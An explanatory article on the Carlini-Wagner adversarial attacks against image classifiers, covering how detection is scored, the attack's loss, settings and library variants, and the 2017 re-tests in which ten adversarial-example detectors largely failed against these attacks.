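# Carlini-Wagner attacks as a test of adversarial-example detectors: detection rates, false alarms and the remaining gap

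## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detection is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network gives it the wrong label. In a common example, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to see. An adversarial-example detector is a rule or a second model meant to flag such inputs and let ordinary ones through. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, published a set of methods for finding adversarial examples, now called the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks. Researchers have used them as a standard hard test for detectors since 2017, when several detectors that caught nearly all the examples from a faster, cruder attack did far worse on CW examples.

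Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the images hard to read left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. They also found that many examples made for one network fooled other networks with a different design or different training data, which is now called transferability. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, that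 causes the model to give a wrong output.

### Classifiers, targets and distances

A classifier here is a neural network that takes an image and outputs one label from a fixed list. Its last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the largest number is the label. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The CW attacks work on the logits because softmax changes the scale of the scores, though not their order.

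An input is natural if nobody made it to fool the classifier, as with the images in an ordinary test set. An attacker who starts from a natural image can aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are harder. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that an attacker can produce an untargeted example by running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. The two kinds of attack therefore tend to produce changes of different sizes, and their detection rates are not interchangeable.

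"Slightly" needs a measure, and the literature uses three. Write the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and compare the natural image with its altered version:

- L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
- L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance: square the change in each pixel, add the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

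In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, turning one black pixel white gives L0, L2 and L-infinity distances of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 instead gives an L0 distance of 784 and an L2 distance of 2.8, but an L-infinity distance of only 0.1. An attack that keeps one distance small can therefore leave the others large, and a detector that is good at spotting many small changes may be poor at spotting a few big ones. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three distances matches human perception perfectly, but they use them because earlier work did.

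Most of the evidence on detectors comes from three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a standard network labels more than 99% of them correctly. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. It is much harder, and the best networks of 2017 reached about 95%. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 images set aside for validation. An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072, while a typical ImageNet classifier takes more than 250,000 numbers as input.

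### The attacks used for comparison

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the attack against which most early detectors proved themselves. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute how the classifier's error on the correct label would change with each pixel, and then move every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

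x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the error that training reduces, and ∇ₓ J the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. The attack needs only one backward pass through the network. It works because small changes to many inputs add up. If a unit in the network takes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then changing each input by ε in the right direction shifts the sum by εmn. With ε at 0.25, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits. They wanted a quick method to illustrate how small changes add up, and did not try to find the smallest change that would cause a mislabelling.

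The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), repeats FGSM in small steps. After each step, it clips the image so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure but usually starts from a random point within the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar error values. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

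Two other common attacks are the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and DeepFool. JSMA keeps L0 small by ranking pixels by how much they would push the classifier towards the target label, changing the most influential ones, and repeating. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reached a chosen wrong label in 97% of attempts on MNIST while altering about 4% of the pixels on average. DeepFool is an untargeted attack that keeps L2 small. It treats the classifier as if straight lines separated the classes, steps to the nearest such boundary, recalculates the boundaries from the new position, and continues until the label changes. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) obtained changes about five times smaller than those of FGSM, and on ImageNet about ten times smaller or more.

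Kurakin and colleagues stress that a classifier may still label an attacked image correctly. On ImageNet, the smallest FGSM change they tried only halved the classifier's accuracy. A detection rate therefore needs a stated denominator, because flagging a failed attack prevents no error. Unless a study counts only successful adversarial examples, meaning attacked inputs that the classifier mislabels, its detection rate partly measures how often the detector flags failed attacks.

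### From correct labels to rejection

Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on natural examples and on adversarial ones made with FGSM, a weak attack, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Defensive distillation instead trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first, and its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then introduced attacks that succeeded against it on every image they tried.

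Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, judged that no defence had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and said this was why recent work had turned to detecting and rejecting them. Their judgement was perhaps a little sweeping, because in the same year Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD and kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks in their tests. But the figure on CIFAR-10 was 46%, which few people would accept in a working system.

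Rejecting an altered picture looks easier than classifying it correctly. A detector only has to flag that something is wrong with the picture, without identifying the panda in it, and the system can then refuse the input or pass it to a person. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) lists detection as one of three main families of countermeasure, along with training for robustness and hiding the gradients that attackers use. But detection adds a new kind of mistake, because a system that can refuse inputs will sometimes refuse good ones.

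### Counting hits and false alarms

Nearly every detector computes a score for an image and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the image is adversarial. For example, one detector that Carlini and Wagner re-tested in 2017 runs the classifier many times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and flags the image if the outputs vary by more than a fixed amount.

Two rates describe the result. The true positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of natural inputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose a tester gives two imaginary detectors the same 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 natural images:

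| Detector and input | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A, 1,000 adversarial | 200 | 800 |
| Detector A, 1,000 natural | 0 | 1,000 |
| Detector B, 1,000 adversarial | 900 | 100 |
| Detector B, 1,000 natural | 700 | 300 |

Detector A has a TPR of 200/1,000, or 20%, and an FPR of zero. Detector B has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 70%. Yet both classify 1,200 of the 2,000 images correctly, so both have an accuracy of 60%. Detector A misses most attacks, but running it has no downside because it never rejects a natural image, whereas Detector B rejects seven natural images in ten, too many for almost any practical use.

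Carlini and Wagner make this point with the same figure: an accuracy of 60% can be very useful or entirely useless, depending on the false positives. They describe the good case as a high TPR with no false positives, which is slightly generous. With an accuracy of 60% and an FPR of zero, the TPR cannot exceed 60% whatever the mix of clean and adversarial images, and with equal numbers of each it is 20%, as for detector A. They are still right that accuracy alone is not enough and that authors should report both the TPR and the FPR.

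A single pair of TPR and FPR values describes a detector at only one threshold. Setting the threshold so that the detector flags more images catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. A detector that guesses at random has equal rates at every threshold, so its curve is the diagonal. A perfect detector's curve rises vertically to a TPR of 100% while the FPR is still zero.

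The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen natural one, counting ties as half. Many papers report only the AUC, which can mislead because it averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. For example, a detector might catch 10% of attacks at an FPR of 1% and 95% at an FPR of 10%. If straight lines join those points to each other and to the corners of the plot, the AUC is about 0.93, but an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per hundred natural images would still miss 90% of attacks.

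Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. Low FPRs matter most where attacks are rare, because false alarms can then easily outnumber correct detections. Small tests also measure low FPRs least reliably. With 1,000 natural images, an FPR of 1% means ten false alarms, so a few unusual images can shift the threshold and change the detection rate.

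### Three kinds of attacker

A detection rate also depends on what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner set out three cases in 2017:

- The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector down to its parameters and searches for inputs that get past the classifier and the detector together.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and rely on transferability.

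In the 2017 re-tests, the zero-knowledge attacker knows everything about the classifier but doesn't know there is a detector. The usual terms, "white-box" and "black-box", obscure this difference. Xu and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has the target network's architecture, parameters and gradients, and black-box when the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Someone can therefore run a white-box attack on a classifier without knowing about its detector. "Detector-unaware" and "detector-aware" are clearer names for this distinction.

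The cases can also be ordered by how much the attacker knows. An attack that is unaware of the detector is the weakest test. Carlini and Wagner hold that any defence should pass it easily; one that fails has no prospect against better-informed attackers. A detector that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only for detectors that stop the unaware attacker but fail against the fully informed one.

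Failing the perfect-knowledge test proves that a detector can be beaten, but passing it is harder to interpret. To fool the classifier and the detector together, the attacker has to choose a single quantity that a computer can minimise step by step, and an attack may fail only because the attacker chose it badly. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

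## How the Carlini-Wagner attacks work

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks in 2016 to test defensive distillation, one of the few defences that seemed to work at the time. Distillation had stopped older attacks for numerical reasons that had little to do with security, and much of the design of the CW attacks serves to avoid those numerical problems.

### Why earlier attacks failed on distilled networks

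In defensive distillation, the defender divides every logit by a number called the temperature, T, before applying softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of 100, for example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 34%, 33% and 33%. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network to imitate it at the same temperature, and then uses the second at a temperature of 1.

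Because softmax divides the logits by 100 during training, the distilled network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for a distilled one. Without the division, logits this large give one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds them to zero. The gradient rounds to zero too, so an attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities cannot start.

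JSMA can work from the logits instead, but it then gives a change in the logit of a very unlikely class as much weight as a change in the logit of a leading class, although only the leading classes affect the label. Distillation magnifies this error along with the logits, and JSMA's success rate fell to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner switched to the gradient of the probabilities, divided the logits by T first so that the gradient no longer vanished, and simplified how the attack picks pixels. Against the distilled network, the modified attack produced the target label on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled one.

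In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner tested distilled networks with three new attacks, one for each distance, and all three succeeded on every image. With a randomly chosen target label, the average L2 distortion was 2.2 on a distilled MNIST network and 1.76 on an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60 and 0.33. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distortion nearly doubled, but an L2 distance of 0.60 is still less than three brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. They also varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST and found that it had no relation to the distance to the nearest adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05).

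### The L2 attack

An attacker wants the smallest change δ that makes the classifier C give the image x a target label t, while every pixel stays between 0 and 1:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Standard optimisation methods cannot easily solve this problem, because a label changes abruptly and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues had already replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. Carlini and Wagner do the same with a better penalty:

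minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is a loss that is zero or less only when the classifier gives the target label, and the constant c sets the weight of this loss relative to the squared distance. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call attacks of this type minimum-norm attacks. They contrast these with fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which search for the worst error within a set distance but don't try to minimize the distance itself.

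Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses. The one they chose is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered image x′. The difference inside the brackets is the amount by which the target class trails the strongest other class. If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the attacker wants the second label, the loss is 4 − 2 = 2, and it falls to zero when the second class draws level.

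The confidence setting κ (kappa) determines how large a lead the attack seeks for the target class. At κ = 0, the loss cannot fall below zero, so once the target class draws level, only the distance term still matters, and it pulls the image back towards the original. At κ = 5, the loss continues to fall until the target class's logit leads by 5. For untargeted attacks, libraries usually replace the logit difference in the loss with the original class's logit minus the largest other logit. An attacker who knows about a detector can also add a term for the detector's score.

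The attack works much better with logits than with probabilities. When Carlini and Wagner replaced logits with probabilities in the formula and changed nothing else, the success rate on MNIST fell from 100% to 44% for a random target and to 18% for the hardest target. They explain the drop by following a straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version. The logit of the target class rises almost evenly along that line, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary.

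If there are only two classes and the target's logit trails by 14, the target's probability is about one in a million, and the slope of that probability is about as small. The constant c has to be around a million before the penalty outweighs the distance added by even a tiny first step. Near the boundary, the slope is hundreds of thousands of times larger, so with the same c the attack moves straight toward the target label, almost regardless of the distance added. No single value of c suits both ends of the path. For one of the losses based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner needed an average c of about a million. With logits, the slope stays roughly constant, so one moderate value works throughout.

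Some losses that start from probabilities failed, but two that use the logarithm of the target's probability succeeded on every image, probably because the logarithm largely undoes softmax. One was nearly as good as the logit loss. The other, cross-entropy, which was the usual choice in earlier work, needed changes about 25% larger for random targets.

### Valid pixels and the choice of c

The attack still has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. It does this by searching over a new variable w, which can take any value, and computing the altered image from it:

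x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the result is always a valid image and the attacker can use any standard optimiser. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each variable, because it reached the same solutions as two simpler methods in fewer steps.

This change of variable matters less than the choice of loss. With the logit loss, resetting out-of-range pixels to the nearest valid value after each step changed images about 2% less on average than tanh did. Putting the limits inside the loss changed them about 18% more, because once a pixel is too far outside the range, the loss no longer has a slope to bring it back.

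If the constant c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never reaches the target label. If it is too large, the first steps go in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest, and the attack ends with an image further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

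Gradient descent can also get stuck at a solution that is best only among those nearby. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner restart the attack from several random points near the original image, each no further from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

The last step is to round each pixel's brightness to a whole number from 0 to 255, as an ordinary image file requires, because the optimiser treats brightness as continuous. Rounding rarely affects FGSM at a step of 0.1, which moves each pixel by about 25 levels. A CW change can average less than one level, so rounding can undo it. If it does, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel value at a time until the image has the target label again. This repair never failed in their tests. Their success rates count only images that still work after rounding.

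### A worked example with four pixels

A linear model with four pixels shows how κ and c work. Suppose the target class trails by 1, and changing the pixels by δ₁ to δ₄ narrows the gap by 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄. The weight vector (4, 2, 2, 1) has Euclidean length √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. Assume the pixels start far enough from 0 and 1 that these limits don't matter.

The smallest L2 change that closes the gap moves each pixel in proportion to its weight. A change of length s in that direction reduces the gap by 5s, so the CW attack at κ = 0 needs a length of 1/5 = 0.2 and stops at the boundary. At κ = 1 the target class must go from trailing by 1 to leading by 1, which takes a length of 2/5 = 0.4. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount. With a step of 0.3 it gains 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, which is 1.7 more than the gap of 1.

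| Attack | Change to the four pixels | L2 distance | Lead of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW L2, κ = 0 | 0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CW L2, κ = 1 | 0.32, 0.16, 0.16, 0.08 | 0.4 | 1 |
| FGSM, step 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Most of the extra distance in the FGSM row comes from overshooting the boundary. FGSM's direction is only slightly inefficient, since with the smallest step that works, 1/9, it would need an L2 distance of 0.22, compared with 0.2 for the CW attack. The overshoot occurs because FGSM users normally fix the step size in advance and apply it to every image, which moves images near a boundary far past it.

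In this model, c determines whether the attack reaches the boundary. At κ = 0, the attack minimises s² + c(1 − 5s) until the gap closes, and this expression is smallest at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at s = 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and fails. Any c of 0.08 or more takes it to the boundary. A search that starts at 0.01, multiplies c by ten until the attack succeeds and then repeatedly halves the interval would first try 0.01, 0.1, 0.055, 0.0775 and 0.08875. Of these, only 0.1 and 0.08875 succeed, and they give the same image because the model is linear. In a real network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, and a smaller c usually gives an image closer to the original.

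### The L0 and L-infinity versions

Counting changed pixels gives no slope to follow, since a pixel counts as changed whether it moves by 0.001 or by 1. The L0 version therefore uses the L2 attack repeatedly to find out which pixels it can do without:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still open to change. At first, this means all of them.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the slope of the loss at that pixel. The product estimates how much the pixel contributed to the success.
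3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and keep it there.
4. Repeat from the previous solution until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last image that worked.

In the four-pixel model, the pixels contribute 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 of the gap of 1. The attack drops the fourth pixel first, then the two middle ones, and finally changes only the first pixel, by 0.25. It therefore changes one pixel instead of four, but the L2 distance is larger. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no pixels and adding the most influential ones. Carlini and Wagner note that their procedure stops when it can remove no more pixels from the set, though a different, smaller set may exist. When they instead dropped the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the slope, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

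The L-infinity distance has a slope, but only for the pixel with the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. A penalty on the maximum pushes the first pixel down and leaves the second free to grow, after which the two swap places, and the attack can go back and forth like this without making progress. The L-infinity version instead penalises all changes above a limit τ:

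minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The limit τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from its current solution; otherwise it stops. In the four-pixel model, the smallest possible L-infinity change is 1/9 (about 0.111) for every pixel. The last limit above that value is 0.122, so the attack can finish up to about 10% above the minimum. Both versions start c at a very low value and double it until the attack succeeds.

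### Distortion and success compared with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner ran their attacks and the earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they reported results for the easiest wrong label to produce, a random wrong label and the hardest one. They counted an attack as successful if it produced the target label, however large the change to the image. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over successful attacks only, with success rates in brackets where they were below 100%.

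| Distance and attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, CW | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| L0, JSMA on logits | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| L2, CW | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2, DeepFool | 0.85 | untargeted only | untargeted only |
| L-infinity, CW | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L-infinity, FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| L-infinity, BIM | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

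On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack makes changes five times smaller than DeepFool's. On MNIST the gap is narrower, with average changes of 1.36 against 2.11. The CIFAR-10 averages for the easiest case are somewhat low because the network labelled only about 80% of the test images correctly, and an image that already has a wrong label needs no change.

FGSM succeeded for only 51% of random targets, even though Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest step that worked on each image. For the other 49%, no step size in the gradient's direction gave the target label. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it cannot change direction when the gradient changes.

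The CW attack loses most of its advantage when compared with BIM, which can adjust its direction at each step. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the L-infinity distortion is 0.013 for CW and 0.014 for BIM, and for the easiest target BIM is slightly better. That last result is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are never worse than earlier ones. A study that uses only the L-infinity version therefore tests with an attack about as strong as BIM on these images. The CW attacks' reputation for very small changes rests mainly on the L2 version.

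On ImageNet, the L-infinity version needed smaller changes than BIM for hard targets, averaging 0.01 for the least likely label against BIM's 0.03. Carlini and Wagner write that they could obtain any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255, or about 0.004. Their averages match this for untargeted attacks (0.004), but were higher for a random target (0.006) and for the least likely label (0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels). Most people still cannot see such changes. The L0 version needed to change an average of 48 pixels out of about 89,000 for an untargeted attack and 410 for a random target. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it considers every pair of pixels.

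The CW attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, although none took more than a few minutes per image.

### Settings that change the result

In a results table, "CW attack" can refer to different attacks, depending on the settings. Changing only the target raises the average L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 from 0.17 for the easiest label to 0.51 for the hardest. On ImageNet, the distortion rises from 0.32 for an untargeted attack to 2.22 for one that targets the least likely label.

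A higher κ moves the image further past the boundary but distorts it more, and it also affects how easily detectors catch the image. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their comparisons but varied it from 0 to 40 to study transfer between networks. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one, and tried the resulting images on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily until κ reached 20 and stayed close to 100% after that. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. They advise anyone proposing a defence to attack it directly with the L2 attack and also to test it on high-confidence examples from an undefended network, because transfer can succeed even when a defence blocks the gradients.

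Whether a value of κ is large depends on the network, because κ is measured in logits. A lead of 20 is very large on an ordinary MNIST network, where the absolute values of the logits add up to 5.8 on average, but small on a distilled one, where they add up to 482.

The remaining settings control how long the attack runs. To compare the losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps for c with 10,000 iterations each, or up to 200,000 iterations per image. They usually needed fewer, since Adam came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Even so, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) judged the CW attack too slow for training robust models, though it described the attack as the state of the art for small L2 changes.

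Most researchers run the attack from a software library, and libraries often shorten it. Foolbox stays fairly close to the original. Perceptron, a library from Baidu (2019), uses far fewer iterations, and ARES uses fewer still. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs only ten iterations per search step by default, though each iteration does more computation because it also adjusts the step size. Torchattacks leaves out the search for c because it takes too long, and fixes c at 1. All five set κ to 0 by default.

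| L2 attack | Search steps for c | Iterations per search step | Maximum iterations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, loss comparison | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Baidu | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Torchattacks | none | 50 | 50 |

Limiting the attack to a thousand iterations per step probably weakens it very little, given how quickly Adam converged in the original tests. With only fifty iterations and a fixed c, however, the attack may fail on some images and change others more than necessary, and either outcome can distort a detection rate. The starting value of c also matters more when there are few search steps, because the search may end before it finds a good value.

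Other details of the code can affect the results without showing up in a results table. If Torchattacks finds no mislabelled image, it returns the natural image unchanged. A tester who leaves such images in the adversarial set will count a miss each time the detector correctly lets one through. The library also keeps the closest mislabelled image it finds without checking whether it meets the margin set by κ, so raising κ may change the output very little. Baidu's L-infinity version penalises only the largest change to any pixel value, an approach Carlini and Wagner tried and rejected because the optimisation oscillated.

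Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations with the same limit on queries to the network, and found that versions of the same attack from different libraries gave significantly different results. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 follow-up, reports that on CIFAR-10 one library's version of auto-PGD, an automated form of PGD, scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. The score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest changes that any of the tested attacks found.

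## Why detectors of fast gradient attacks missed Carlini-Wagner examples in the 2017 re-tests

In early 2017, several groups published detectors that caught nearly every FGSM example, usually without having tried them on CW examples. Carlini and Wagner took the ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any and ran their L2 attack against them. They judged six of the ten significantly less effective than people had believed, even when the attacker did not know that a detector was in place. They do not say which six, and the count depends on whether detectors that failed only on CIFAR-10 are included. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade any of the ten.

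### How Carlini and Wagner set up the tests

Carlini and Wagner could not get source code for seven of the ten methods, even after writing to the authors, so they rewrote those from the published descriptions. They used a standard network with 99.4% accuracy for MNIST and a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, with 91.5% accuracy for CIFAR-10. All the attacks were targeted. The average L2 distortion needed to fool the undefended network was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. If spread evenly over the image, that is about 19 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel on MNIST and less than one on CIFAR-10.

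For the detector-unaware tests, Carlini and Wagner used CW examples to train the detectors that need adversarial images for training. This gave these detectors an advantage, because a real defender cannot count on having samples of an attack beforehand. They also ran several of the detectors on FGSM or JSMA examples and found high detection rates, so coding mistakes are unlikely to explain all the poor results on CW.

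### What the ten detectors measure

The most direct approach is to train a network to recognise adversarial images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, add an "outlier class" to the classifier and retrain it to put adversarial images there. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to sort images into natural and adversarial. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, also train a second network, but feed it the output of one of the classifier's inner layers instead of the image.

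Three methods use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least by how much of the variation in the training images they explain. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel noticed that adversarial images have unusually large weights on the last patterns, which natural images hardly use, and proposed checking those weights to detect attacks. Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues kept only the first patterns, for example 20 out of 784 on MNIST, and trained the classifier on the weights of those patterns, so that an attacker gains nothing by changing the others. Their method flags nothing, so strictly speaking it is not a detector. Xin Li and Fuxin Li applied PCA to the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. In their cascade, a simple linear classifier examines each layer in turn, and the system accepts an image only if all of these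 linear classifiers accept it.

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a statistical test that compares a batch of incoming images with a batch of known natural ones using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is the largest difference in a function's average value between the two batches, over all functions in a chosen family. Carlini and Wagner shuffled the two batches together many times, recomputing the MMD each time, to see whether the original difference could be due to chance. The test can show that an attack is under way, but it cannot identify which images are adversarial.

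Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, contributed two scores. Their density score measures how closely an image resembles the training images of the class that the classifier assigned to it. If φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer for image x, and X is the set of training images with the predicted label, the score is

K(x) = (1/|X|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over every s in X

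A training image very close to x adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The parameter σ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. The detector flags images with low scores.

Their dropout score is the total variance of the classifier's probabilities over L runs with random parts of the network switched off. With ŷᵢ for the probabilities in run i,

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖ŷᵢ‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σ ŷᵢ‖²

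If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. Suppose there are two classes, and half the runs give them 90% and 10% while the other half give 70% and 30%. Then U is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner flagged images with U above this value. They used 30 runs per image and found that any number above 20 gave similar results.

Li and Li also proposed the last method, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it and then classifies the blurred image. They called the method overly simplistic.

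### Results when the attacker did not know of the detector

The table's results on earlier attacks come from the re-tests where possible, and otherwise from the inventors. Carlini and Wagner did not report an FPR where a CW column shows only a detection rate.

| Detector | Earlier attacks | CW on MNIST | CW on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA | 98.5% | 70% at 40% FPR |
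| Separate binary classifier | nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA | 98% | 70% at 40% FPR |
| Network on inner layers | 99% of FGSM or JSMA | not tested | 81% at 28% FPR |
| PCA of the image | reported to separate them | detects, no rate given | no detectable difference |
| Classifier on first PCA patterns | no detector-unaware rate | no detector-unaware rate | not tested |
| Cascade on inner layers, first stage | 80% at 0% FPR (ImageNet) | 62% at 37% FPR | 56% at 40% FPR |
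| MMD test on batches | detects 50 FGSM or 100 JSMA images (MNIST) | misses 100 images | misses 10,000 images |
| Density score | AUC of 0.85–0.93 together with dropout | detects, no rate given | fails, no rate given |
| Dropout score | 96% at under 1% FPR (MNIST) | 75% | 95% |
| Mean blur | removes FGSM examples | 80% no longer mislabelled | no rate given |

Gong and colleagues reported that their detector flagged essentially all FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and no more than about 1% of natural ones. A detection rate of 70% at an FPR of 40% is therefore a failure on a dataset where the method had seemed to work almost perfectly. Carlini and Wagner judge the outlier class and the binary classifier leniently, remarking that neither method claims to work on CIFAR-10, but that remark conflicts with the result Gong and colleagues reported.

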